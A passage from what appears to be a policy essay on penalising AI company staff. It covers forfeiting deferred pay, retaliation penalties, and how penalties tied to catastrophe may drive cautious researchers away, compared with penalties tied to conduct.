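| Other technical staff | Their job and unvested shares | Deliberately hiding a danger or disabling a safeguard |
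| Risk assessors | Their job, but no company shares | Falsifying a result |

Retaliation is a useful trigger for penalties because it happens long before a catastrophe and usually leaves a record. Gitau and colleagues propose up to a year in prison for managers who knowingly retaliate, and up to five years if the employee had reported a serious danger. Their proposed fine for individuals is only $10,000, which would hardly matter to an AI executive compared with forfeiting several million dollars of deferred pay. A company could write such a forfeiture into contracts without waiting for Congress.

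### The most cautious may leave first

A penalty for catastrophe discourages the people most worried about one from joining the company. Suppose two equally skilled researchers are considering a job where they would lose $10 million of pay if a catastrophe happened within five years. One puts the chance at 5% and the other at 0.1%, so the first has an expected loss of $500,000 and the second $10,000. If the company offers both the same salary, it is more likely to hire the less worried researcher.

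If release authority also carried personal exposure, a worried manager might refuse a promotion to that job, leaving it to someone who sees no danger. Cautious people already have other reasons to leave. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who then gave dire public warnings about AI. Someone like that may do more good outside the company, but the company loses a person who might have objected to the next release.

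Penalties based on conduct would reduce this problem. If executives lose pay only for skipping tests, hiding incidents or punishing people who report them, careful candidates can expect to keep their money whether they think the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 0.1%. Careless candidates would be more likely to lose pay, if the company or regulator catches enough breaches.
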